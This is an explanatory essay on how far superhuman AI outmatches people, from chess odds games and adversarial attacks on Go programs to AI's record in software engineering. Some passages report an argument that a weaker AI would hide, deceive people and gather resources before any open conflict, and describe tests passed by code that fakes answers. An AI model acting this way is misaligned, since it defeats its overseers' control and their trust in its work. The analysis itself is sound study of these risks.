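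In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used handicap games to challenge an argument by Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and concluded that one cannot expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal, who estimated their own rating at about 1100, played the chess engine Stockfish 14 with different handicaps. They won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, and about half when it started without its two bishops. When it started without one rook, they lost about 20 games before getting a draw and needed around 30 more to win once.

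Their method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces. At queen odds, the amateur starts with 39 points of material to Stockfish's 30, an advantage of 30%. After both sides exchange all their knights and bishops, the amateur leads 27 to 18, an advantage of 50% in a simpler position. titotal argued that humanity would similarly start with far more resources than a rogue AI. If people discovered the AI early, it might face the world's militaries while still depending on people for electricity and servers.

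This experiment's results depended on using Stockfish. titotal's Lichess ratings were 1200 at blitz and 1600 at rapid. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* reports that in spring 2025, a player needed a Lichess blitz rating of 2767 to break even with Leela's queen-odds bot at three minutes plus two seconds per move, or 2607 if the human had the white pieces. An amateur who beats Stockfish at queen odds would probably lose most games to this bot.

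A weak player can still beat a much stronger one if the handicap is large enough. One person who had played about fifteen ordinary games of chess beat Leela when it started without both knights and both bishops, though only after repeated attempts. titotal's general point therefore holds, but a weak player needs far more extra pieces than the experiment suggested. Engineers can also improve the stronger side after everyone has agreed on a safe handicap, as happened with knight odds.

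How much a handicap helps also depends on who receives it. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon blunder a piece anyway. People's greater resources would be a huge advantage in a real conflict if they are as competent at it as masters are at chess, but would do them little good if they are more like the eight-year-old. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* compared people to a four-year-old in their third game who keeps forgetting the rules, though this is an intuition that nobody has a good way to test.

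A more important difference is that a chess player cannot recruit new pieces, except by promoting a pawn in full view of the opponent. Another commenter argued that an intelligent player with few resources would avoid open conflict and instead hide, make alliances, deceive people and acquire resources until the imbalance was gone. In a scenario where an AI fights every army from a single server farm, the AI has therefore already made a bad choice. An AI might also find moves that people didn't know existed, such as a new technology, whereas both players in chess know every legal move.

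titotal had already conceded that secrets, technology and betrayal favour the more intelligent side. What remains in dispute is the early period, when the AI would still need people's computers and electricity and would have to gather resources without anyone stopping it. Chess has no equivalent of that period, so the answer depends on how well people monitor and secure real systems. Speed matters here too. Chess players take turns, but a fast AI could take many actions while people were still deciding on one, which would make Leela's blitz results the more relevant comparison.

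### Games with a ceiling

A game's rules may limit what any player can achieve. A careful person can draw every game of tic-tac-toe against a superintelligence, because the game is small enough to learn a safe reply to every move. Greater skill at tic-tac-toe helps only against someone who makes mistakes.

A person can be certain of beating a superintelligence at some games. In nim, players take turns removing one or more counters from a single pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the first player should take two counters from the pile of three. That leaves 1, 4 and 5, which are 001, 100 and 101 in binary. Written one above another, these numbers have an even number of ones in each column. Any move the opponent makes will leave at least one column with an odd number of ones, and the first player can always make every column even again. Even a child who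 moves first and keeps doing this will take the last counter.

Checkers also limits how much greater skill can achieve, but that limit is harder for a person to reach. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They solved the game "weakly", meaning they found a way to secure the draw from the starting position, but not the best move in every position that could arise. Strong programs had already come close to this standard. In 2004, the programs KingsRow and Cake++ drew 620 of the 624 games they played against each other. Most people would lose to either program because they could not find all the moves needed to draw.

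Chess is probably similar. Nobody has solved it, but computers have worked out perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, and a superintelligence could not improve on that play. The best engines often draw with one another. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* gives the scores of five Fischer random chess championship finals between 2019 and 2023, in which 123 of the 220 games were draws. If Stockfish is already close to perfect, a superintelligence might beat it only occasionally. Carlsen would still lose nearly every game to either of them.

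A ceiling on performance protects people from being far outperformed only where they can get close to it. Domains in which an ordinary person can learn to perform perfectly are usually too simple to be worth much. In more valuable domains, such as forecasting and persuasion, people disagree about how high the ceiling is.

### Limits on prediction and computation

Greater intelligence doesn't help much with a question that nobody has enough information to answer. One commenter on titotal's essay gave the example of forecasting the weather on a particular day a year from now. A brilliant meteorologist and an ordinary person would do about equally well, because both could only rely on the seasonal average.

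AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* bases a more precise version of this argument on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow exponentially, so even someone who knows the system's laws exactly cannot predict its behavior for long. In pinball, for example, a tiny change in where the ball hits a round pin changes the angle at which it leaves, and the difference is larger by the next pin.

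Suppose each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's predicted position by five, and a prediction becomes useless when the error exceeds 25 millimetres, roughly the width of the ball. If the initial error is e, the error after n bounces is e × 5ⁿ.

| Initial error | Last useful prediction | Error at that point | Error one bounce later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3 bounces | 12.5 mm | 62.5 mm |
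| 100 nanometres, 1,000 times smaller | 7 bounces | 7.8 mm | 39 mm |
| 0.1 nanometres, 1,000,000 times smaller | 12 bounces | 24.4 mm | 122 mm |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only log(1,000)/log(5), or about 4.3, bounces, however good the original measurement was. The last row already requires measuring the ball's position to about the width of an atom. Even if a superintelligence built much better instruments than people can, it still could not predict the thirteenth bounce.

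The superintelligence can still be good at pinball, because a player can watch the ball and use the flippers when it comes near, without having predicted its path twelve bounces earlier. The commenter who raised the weather example similarly suggested that controlling the planet's weather might take fewer resources than predicting it a year ahead. Averages can also be predictable when individual events are not, as with repeated coin tosses. So chaos limits plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions much more than it limits a system that can observe what happens and correct its course.

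Genewein and colleagues list other limits that would apply to any superintelligence:

- Physics limits how fast information can travel, how much of it fits in a given space, and how quickly and efficiently a computer can process it.
- Experiments happen in real time unless a simulation can replace them, which is difficult for weather, living organisms, economies and societies.
- Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to produce with the resources available.
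- Measurements have finite precision, and knowledge of the world is incomplete, so some things will remain unpredictable or impossible to control.
- Some problems need an impractical amount of computation.
- No program can answer every mathematical question or determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop.

Some of these limits are so far above human performance that they hardly affect the comparison with people. Light travels millions of times faster than a nerve signal, so a machine could be far below that limit and still think much faster than any person. Real-time experiments are a more practical constraint. If no simulation can predict accurately enough whether a treatment will still work after five years, a superintelligence may have to wait five years to find out. It could still choose a better treatment to test or learn more from each patient.

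The computational limits resemble chaos in that large improvements can bring small gains. If a planner has to make 60 yes-or-no choices and can find the best combination only by checking every one, there are 2⁶⁰ combinations to check, or about a billion billion. A computer a thousand times faster could handle about 70 choices in the same time, because each extra choice doubles the work.

But people rarely need the best possible answer, and many real problems have structure that makes checking every possibility unnecessary. Genewein and colleagues note that these limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods can work well with far less computation. Stockfish, for example, plays chess well without having solved it. They also say that their list of limits gives no easy way to determine whether a superintelligence could, for instance, cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial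 climate. Although the limits rule out omnipotence, a system could still be far more capable than people within them.

### Hidden weaknesses

A program with a strong average record can still handle some positions badly. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows that it is easy to construct positions that people judge better than Stockfish does. In one, White has extra pieces but no way to make progress, and a person can see at once that the game is a draw. Such positions seldom arise in ordinary games, so they hardly affect Stockfish's rating and give a person little chance of beating it.

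In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a far more damaging weakness in KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go better than any human professional. They trained other programs specifically to defeat it. The attacking program learned what led to wins by repeatedly playing a fixed version of KataGo, whereas in ordinary self-play both sides learn. The attacker could also use KataGo's neural network during its search to predict KataGo's replies.

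An attack on the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of games at settings where KataGo plays at a superhuman level. The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then gradually surrounded it. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones, and it lost so many that it lost the game. An earlier attack was less convincing because it relied on KataGo ending the game too early under a particular set of scoring rules. The ring attack did not depend on that technicality.

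The attackers were not good at Go in general, and an amateur could beat one of them. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats the amateur, and the amateur beats the attacker. Elo ratings cannot describe this circle because they rank all players on a single scale. They predict KataGo's results well against opponents who play ordinary Go, but not against one that has learned to exploit KataGo's particular mistakes.

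People could learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program in early 2023 without a computer's help during the games. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs, so it did not depend on an error specific to KataGo's code.

KataGo had played millions of games against itself without discovering the weakness. Its main developer, writing about a different part of its training in the discussion of titotal's essay, explained that the same neural network plays both sides, so if one side finds a trick that works too well, the other learns to avoid it. By the same reasoning, if the network wrongly judges a ring of stones to be safe, neither side has much reason to attack it, and the mistake can survive.

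*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tom Tseng and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness: training on positions taken from the attack, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood new attackers trained against the improved program.

Pelrine's wins over KataGo are the best evidence that a system can be superhuman by ordinary measures and still lose to people. They also suggest that KataGo does not meet a stricter standard for superintelligence, which is that nobody should be able to predict the direction of its mistakes. Pelrine knew in advance what kind of mistake the program would make.

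Defeating a superintelligence this way would be harder. The researchers had a copy of KataGo that never changed, and they could lose to it as often as they liked while they trained the attacker. KataGo couldn't detect during a match that it was repeatedly falling for the same trick. A more general system might detect this, and might prevent a second attempt. A company can test copies of its own AI system this way before release, so the method is more promising for finding flaws than for winning a later conflict.

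### What chess has that most work lacks

Handicap games and engine matches are unusually clean experiments, partly because chess has four properties that are rare elsewhere:

- Both players see the whole position. In most work, important facts are missing, and other people may be hiding them. Greater intelligence can draw better conclusions from the available facts, but it cannot always replace a fact that nobody has collected. Hidden information can also help the more capable side, which may be better at concealing its plans.
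- The rules stay fixed. During the Second World War, Germany forged British banknotes in Operation Bernhard. A commenter on titotal's essay suggested that an attack of this kind, taken much further, could have destroyed the monetary system. Another replied that the government could have used tax and bank records to restore people's balances and then issued more secure notes. A chess player facing a lost position cannot change the rules in this way.
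- A program can simulate every move exactly. A manager considering a new product has to guess how customers and competitors will respond, and errors in the early guesses affect all the later ones.
- There is one opponent, who wants the opposite result. Most work involves colleagues, customers and rivals whose interests partly overlap, so a less capable person can do well by finding good partners. A more capable AI could recruit people to help it, and people could use other AI systems against it. titotal suggests that a weaker AI that people can control might defeat a much more intelligent one that they cannot, if it had enough human support.

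## How far AI has surpassed software engineers

Software is more like chess than most work is, because a computer can run a program and check its output in seconds, and a failed attempt usually does almost no harm. AI systems now beat the best software engineers in programming contests, much as chess engines beat grandmasters. But contests cover only a small part of what professional programmers do. They also change existing code, carry out projects that take months and decide what to build. AI's record on these tasks is much more mixed.

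### Why software suits machine learning

Engineers routinely write tests, which are small programs that run another program and compare its output with the right answer. A test for a sorting program might give it the numbers 3, 1 and 2 and check that it returns 1, 2 and 3. Companies that train AI models can use such tests to score the models' code. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that scored well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to this method. The method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

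An AI can practice programming almost as easily as AlphaZero could play chess against itself, but its results are judged less reliably. The rules of chess determine the result of every game, whereas tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A program that always returned 1, 2 and 3, whatever numbers it received, would pass the test above. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looks for this kind of cheating in its own experiments, first with automatic checks and then with several human reviewers, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

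In software, many copies of a model can also work on the same problem at once. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The real gain is smaller because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. This approach also depends on having tests that identify the successful attempt, since otherwise somebody would have to read ten programs to find it.

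AlphaCode, which DeepMind announced in February 2022, generated a huge number of candidate programs for each problem, then filtered and grouped them until only a few remained to submit. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) gives a more recent example of this approach. A fairly small model scored 130 points on the problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students. Further training using 22,000 selected problems raised its score to 291. A procedure that generated, evaluated and refined different solutions then raised the score to 468, enough for a gold medal, without changing the model.

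### Programming contests

In a typical programming contest, entrants receive precisely stated problems and submit programs, which an automatic judge runs on hidden test cases. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) put AlphaCode at roughly the level of the median competitor on Codeforces, a website that hosts contests and rates entrants. *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022) reports that AlphaCode ranked in the top 54% of more than 5,000 participants, and that its estimated rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. AlphaCode therefore looked average or well above average, depending on the comparison group.

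AI took about three and a half years to go from there to a perfect score at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main contest for university teams. At the 2025 World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, the best human team solved 11, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. The Decoder (2025) reported that OpenAI's system had the same five hours as the students and sent its answers to an official judge. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that the system's first answer was right on 11 problems and that the hardest took nine submissions. OpenAI used a group of general-purpose models, none trained specifically for the ICPC.

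People stayed ahead of AI for longer in heuristic contests, where nobody can find the best answer in the time available and entrants are scored on how good their solutions are. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that has entered several, compares the problems to industrial ones such as organising deliveries or scheduling factory production. In the 2025 heuristic final of AtCoder, a Japanese contest platform, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat OpenAI's model. GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives the scores as about 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5%. The model worked on its own for ten hours and led for most of them. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that Psyho overtook it at the last moment.

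Sakana's own agent improved quickly over the same period. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent placed 21st among 1,000 human participants in a May 2025 contest. By January 2026 it had won a contest against 804 people, using a method the contest's designers had not anticipated. *AI defeats all programmers at international tournament* (Aliyeva, 2026) reports that taking part cost Sakana roughly $1,300, mostly in fees for other companies' models.

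OpenAI's system easily won the heuristic contest at the 2026 AtCoder finals, even though the organisers had chosen a problem that they thought would favour people. In Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Psyho guessed that humans would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to estimate. OpenAI also entered the algorithm division, which requires exact solutions. Its models had not been good enough for that division a year earlier, but this time its system solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) gives the score as 8,300 points to the runner-up's 4,300.

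| Contest | AI system's result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | 1.65 trillion points | 1.81 trillion points |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 problems |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
| IOI, 2026 | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 of 600 points |

The IOI result in the last row comes from Ginsburg, whose team entered a larger model under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. It is a weaker comparison with software engineers than the AtCoder result, because even the best IOI contestant is still at school, while the AtCoder finalists are among the strongest competitive programmers in the world.

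The AtCoder result is credible even though OpenAI sponsored the finals and its system used extra computing power during the contest. The system had no internet access, people watched it struggle for hours with one problem before solving it, and separate teams have produced similar results elsewhere. On the five-step scale, AI is now at least weakly superhuman at contest programming, and probably strongly superhuman. The chess comparison works best for this part of software engineering because contests, like chess, have fixed rules and a definite winner. A contest program has no users, doesn't have to fit in with old code, and doesn't need to be maintained.

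### Changing existing code

Most engineers spend much of their time working on code that other people wrote. The best-known test of this work was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source projects. A model receives the code and a bug report, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests.

OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so a high score could partly reflect memory. It also checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore score well below 100%, and a nearly perfect score would be suspicious because the model might have remembered what the faulty tests required. OpenAI later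 stopped relying on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, too.

The results of newer comparisons depend on which benchmarks they include. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, called the model state of the art in software engineering. The research institute Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, disagreed. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 164 on the software benchmarks, compared with 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, although Astra was ahead overall. These scores don't measure how either model compares with an engineer, because the scale ranks models against one another.

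Data from inside AI companies come closer to answering that question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete tasks for its researchers without help. In October 2026 they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success rates varied widely by type of work. A Russian news report on the same figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds two of the rates below.

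| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models for users | 25% |

The two tasks at the top involve little or no new code. The one at the bottom is demanding engineering on a large existing system, and the agents failed at it three times out of four. Researchers tend to hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make these rates understate progress. Some of the tasks may also have been unclear or impossible. Still, an engineer who completed a quarter of such assignments without help would not be outpacing other engineers.

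Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in a newsletter for AI engineers and based on early access to the model, concluded that Astra was a "fully capable" AI engineer that could deploy and debug entire systems in one attempt. Epoch, an AI research institute, set a stricter standard when it gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index. Because the tasks came from a research institute, they are only indirect evidence about software firms. Both accounts could be right if the models often produce excellent work but not dependably enough for an employer to stop checking it.

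### Long projects

METR's "time horizon" is the most widely quoted measure of how large a software task an AI can complete. It is the length of task that a model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would take. When the model succeeds, it typically finishes several times faster than that person would.

METR calculates the horizon in three steps. It first pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For times of two and eight hours, this is four hours.) Then it runs each model six times on every task. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. One can write the curve as

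P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a made-up model with a horizon of eight hours and b = 1, the curve gives these values:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 94% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

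The same model therefore has a horizon of eight hours at 50% reliability, two hours at 80% and five minutes at 99%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the headline figure, pointing out that success half the time is little evidence of reliability and that engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years. METR does publish 80% horizons, but says that measuring 99% horizons would take many more tasks, all very short.

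In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes a task that involves writing code to match payments from different time zones and currencies without counting any twice. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete the task.

Horizons have grown very quickly. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the original ChatGPT model); 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023; 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024; 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025; and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to METR (2026), the horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis on a discussion forum, puts the doubling time at about three and a half months for models released from 2024 onwards, or a tenfold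 increase each year.

The recent values are unreliable because METR has too few tasks that the newest models fail. To find the task length at which success drops to 50%, it needs tasks well beyond that length, and it has few that take people longer than a day or two. Small choices in the analysis also matter more than they used to. In March 2026, correcting a mistake in METR's curve-fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours is below that limit, but its range of uncertainty runs from 5 to 66 hours.

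In November 2026, METR released longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding.

A more basic problem is that METR's tasks may not represent real projects well. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results a computer can score. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists further differences that METR has acknowledged: the tasks involve no other people, resources are rarely scarce and few tasks carry severe penalties for mistakes. He concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion goes too far, because a model that can write the payment program can do something that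 used to take an expert three days, even if it can't yet run the payments department. But METR agrees that its "two hours" label means the time a new hire or a freelancer would need, and that somebody who already knew the project might need much less.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam uses the companies' own data to estimate that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam notes that people had expected some of this gap, because an insider can be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. Allowing for the full factor of ten still leaves a gap of three or four times.

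His figure for OpenAI includes an upward adjustment for unclear tasks and broken tools, so it is partly a judgment, but it passes a simple check. A curve like METR's, drawn through OpenAI's two published success rates (placed at three hours and six hours or slightly less), reaches 50% at a little over two hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. This curve is flatter than the one in the table above, so agents doing real work fail fairly often even on short tasks. Length is apparently not the main difficulty, since missing context and vague instructions can ruin a ten-minute job as easily as a ten-hour one.

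On the right project, though, AI can already do in days what would have taken a team of engineers years. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs, used AI to port it in 11 days, a job of 535,496 lines, or nearly 49,000 a day. An engineer who wrote 100 finished lines every working day would need more than twenty years to write that many. Line count is a poor measure of work, but no plausible correction for that would let one person match the AI's speed.

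A port is about as close to a benchmark as a large project gets. The old program already does what the new one must do, so nobody has to decide what to build, and engineers can compare the two automatically. They can also split the code among many agents. Sumner knew Bun as well as anyone and could tell when something was going wrong. The result is strong evidence that size alone no longer stops AI, but it doesn't show much about projects whose goals change halfway through.

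### Deciding what to build

Engineers and their managers choose which problems are worth writing a program for, which features to leave out and when a design is good enough. Few of these decisions have tests. A bad decision may take a year to show up, and nobody can then check how a different choice would have turned out.

OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from. Those who worked on safety and the later stages of training said people had come up with all of them, although models helped carry them out. Researchers on the first stage of training said they had developed some solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Staff still considered themselves better than AI at picking promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing, though they have an obvious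 interest in believing this. One of them, quoted in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, agreed that people were still better but was not at all sure this would last long.

For its November 2026 tasks, METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI and had its own researchers score the proposals, so the results do not rely on people rating themselves. The researchers found none of the proposals useful. They may have been hard to please because the models were attempting their job, but bias alone would not easily explain why they rejected every one.

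### More code than results

AI has greatly increased the amount of code that people produce. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged (accepted into the main version of a program) in May. Anthropic sells Claude and measured this itself. The share of code also doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. An engineer who spends an hour specifying and checking a change that once took an hour to type has saved no time, even if Claude wrote all of the code.

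He and colleagues (2026) found that pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody has to review before merging, numbered 2.09 times the baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The effect shrinks as the measure moves from writing code to results a user would notice.

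People also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a trial published in July 2025, METR randomly chose whether 16 experienced developers could use AI on each of 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

Those tools are long out of date. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. Those choices make the follow-up almost useless as a measurement, but professionals who refuse to do a task without AI, even for pay, evidently think they would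 lose a lot by doing so.

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) covers an 11-week METR investigation, in which users of the company's best unreleased model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The models they were building improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 2025 trial gives reason to doubt the self-reported figure, but even if it is right, it can be consistent with the 1.9-fold increase.

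### Amdahl's law

Making one part of a job faster helps only as much as that part contributes to the total. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this point about hardware in 1967. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes 30% of a project that lasts 100 days, and meetings, design, review and waiting take the rest. If coding becomes 100 times as fast, its 30 days shrink to 0.3 days. The project then takes 70.3 days, so it is about 1.4 times as fast as before. Even infinitely fast coding would only shorten it to 70 days.

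| Share of the work that speeds up | Twice as fast | 10 times | 100 times | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

The figures from Demirer, Musolff and Yang fit this pattern. If we treat more coding activity as faster coding, a 180% rise makes coding 2.8 times as fast. Releases would then become 1.3 times as frequent if coding were about 36% of the work of making one. This check is rough, since 180% was the largest effect they found, but it means that a big rise in code and a small rise in releases need no special explanation.

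The other 70% can change too, which loosens the limit set by Amdahl's law. AI can help with design and review, and faster coding can change how people work, for instance when a team builds three versions of a feature and tries them out instead of arguing about which to build. But if an agent produces twice as many changes and people must still read each one, review takes longer than before, and the project may not speed up at all. A project runs at the machine's speed only when an AI can do nearly everything in it, which is one reason deciding what to build matters so much.

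### The "superhuman coder"

The Timelines Forecast of *AI 2027* defines a "superhuman coder", a milestone more demanding than winning contests but much narrower than superintelligence. A company reaches it when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. On average, each agent must complete the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the agents must cover the specialities of all its researchers. The definition leaves out the hardest part of the job, choosing which experiments to run, but the bar is still very high because 30 times as many workers at 30 times the speed would do 900 times the work.

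| Requirement | Evidence from late 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 agents per engineer | About 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day at OpenAI | Not in ordinary use |
| 5% of the computing budget | Published usage does not give the share | Unknown |
| 30 times the best engineer's speed | Several times as fast as METR's contractors, on tasks the agents complete | Apparently not |
| Able to do the coding tasks in AI research | 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks completed without help | No |
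| Every researcher's speciality | From 79% on monitoring down to 25% on code that runs models | No |

The number of copies is the requirement closest to being met. By mid-October, more than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers had at least 16 agents running at once. The top tenth of users each spent around $23,000 or more a day at list prices, compared with $2,400 for the median researcher. If $2,400 buys roughly 5.7 agent workdays, $23,000 would buy about 55. There is probably enough money and computing hardware to run 30 agents for each engineer today, at least for engineers who know how to use them.

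Speed is harder to judge because it means little for tasks an agent fails. If an agent takes ten minutes over an eight-hour task but gets it right a third of the time, the total time includes the time somebody spends finding the failed attempts. Current systems clearly fall short on reliability and breadth. Anthropic's unreleased models may be closer than these figures suggest, but a self-reported factor of 12 for people working with AI would still be well below 30 for an AI working alone.

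AI systems in late 2026 are far better than software engineers at contests and vastly faster at some large, well-specified jobs, but they are less dependable than a good engineer at much ordinary work. This could change soon, since OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. But that rate can double only once more, to 92%, and more training on tests may help least with the tasks that remain.

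### Limits on any programmer

There are some questions about programs that no engineer, human or machine, can answer in every case. Suppose a perfect checker could correctly determine whether any given program will ever delete a particular file. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, stops without touching the file if the checker predicts deletion, and deletes the file otherwise. The checker would be wrong either way, so no perfect checker can exist.

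The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a general version in 1953. No program can decide, for every program, any question about what it computes, except for trivial questions whose answer is the same for all programs. This rules out a machine that finds every bug in every program. It leaves plenty of room above human ability, however, because a checker may answer "unknown" in some cases, and engineers can write programs in a restricted style that makes them easier to prove correct. A superintelligence could verify far more software than people can and still be subject to the theorem. (So are people, who gain no advantage from it.)

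Unstated requirements are a more common obstacle. Suppose a customer asks for a program that splits a restaurant bill equally among three friends. If the bill is $10, one friend has to pay $3.34 and the others $3.33, but the customer never said who pays the extra cent. A good engineer notices this and asks. A superintelligence might notice a thousand such gaps in a larger system and correctly guess what the customer would want for most of them from the way similar businesses work. But sometimes the customer has no preference yet, or two departments want opposite things. In those cases there is no existing answer for even a superintelligence to find, and the people who will use the program have to decide.

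## Whether superiority at software would spread to everything else

There are three main arguments that a system better than people at software would come to surpass them in other domains. The system might design a better AI, which then designs an even better one. It might write a specialist program for each domain. Or expertise in every domain might rest on the same few skills, so that a machine with enough of them could become an expert in anything.

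### A better designer builds a better designer

Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. This starts from a machine that is already better at everything, so it does not explain how a system that is only better at software would get there. A version that starts from software needs five steps:

1. A system is better than people at writing software.
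2. Building AI consists mostly of writing software, and the system is good at the rest of the work too.
3. So the system can build better AI than people can.
4. The AI it builds is better in other domains as well, not only at software.
5. The cycle continues until the latest system surpasses people in virtually every domain.

The rest of the work includes choosing which experiments to run, and evidence from late 2026 suggests that models did this poorly. METR's researchers found none of the models' proposals for new evaluations useful. People often assume, without saying so, that better software will lead to better performance elsewhere. But a system that can recognise improvements only by running tests may produce successors that pass more tests and are no better at judging a job applicant.

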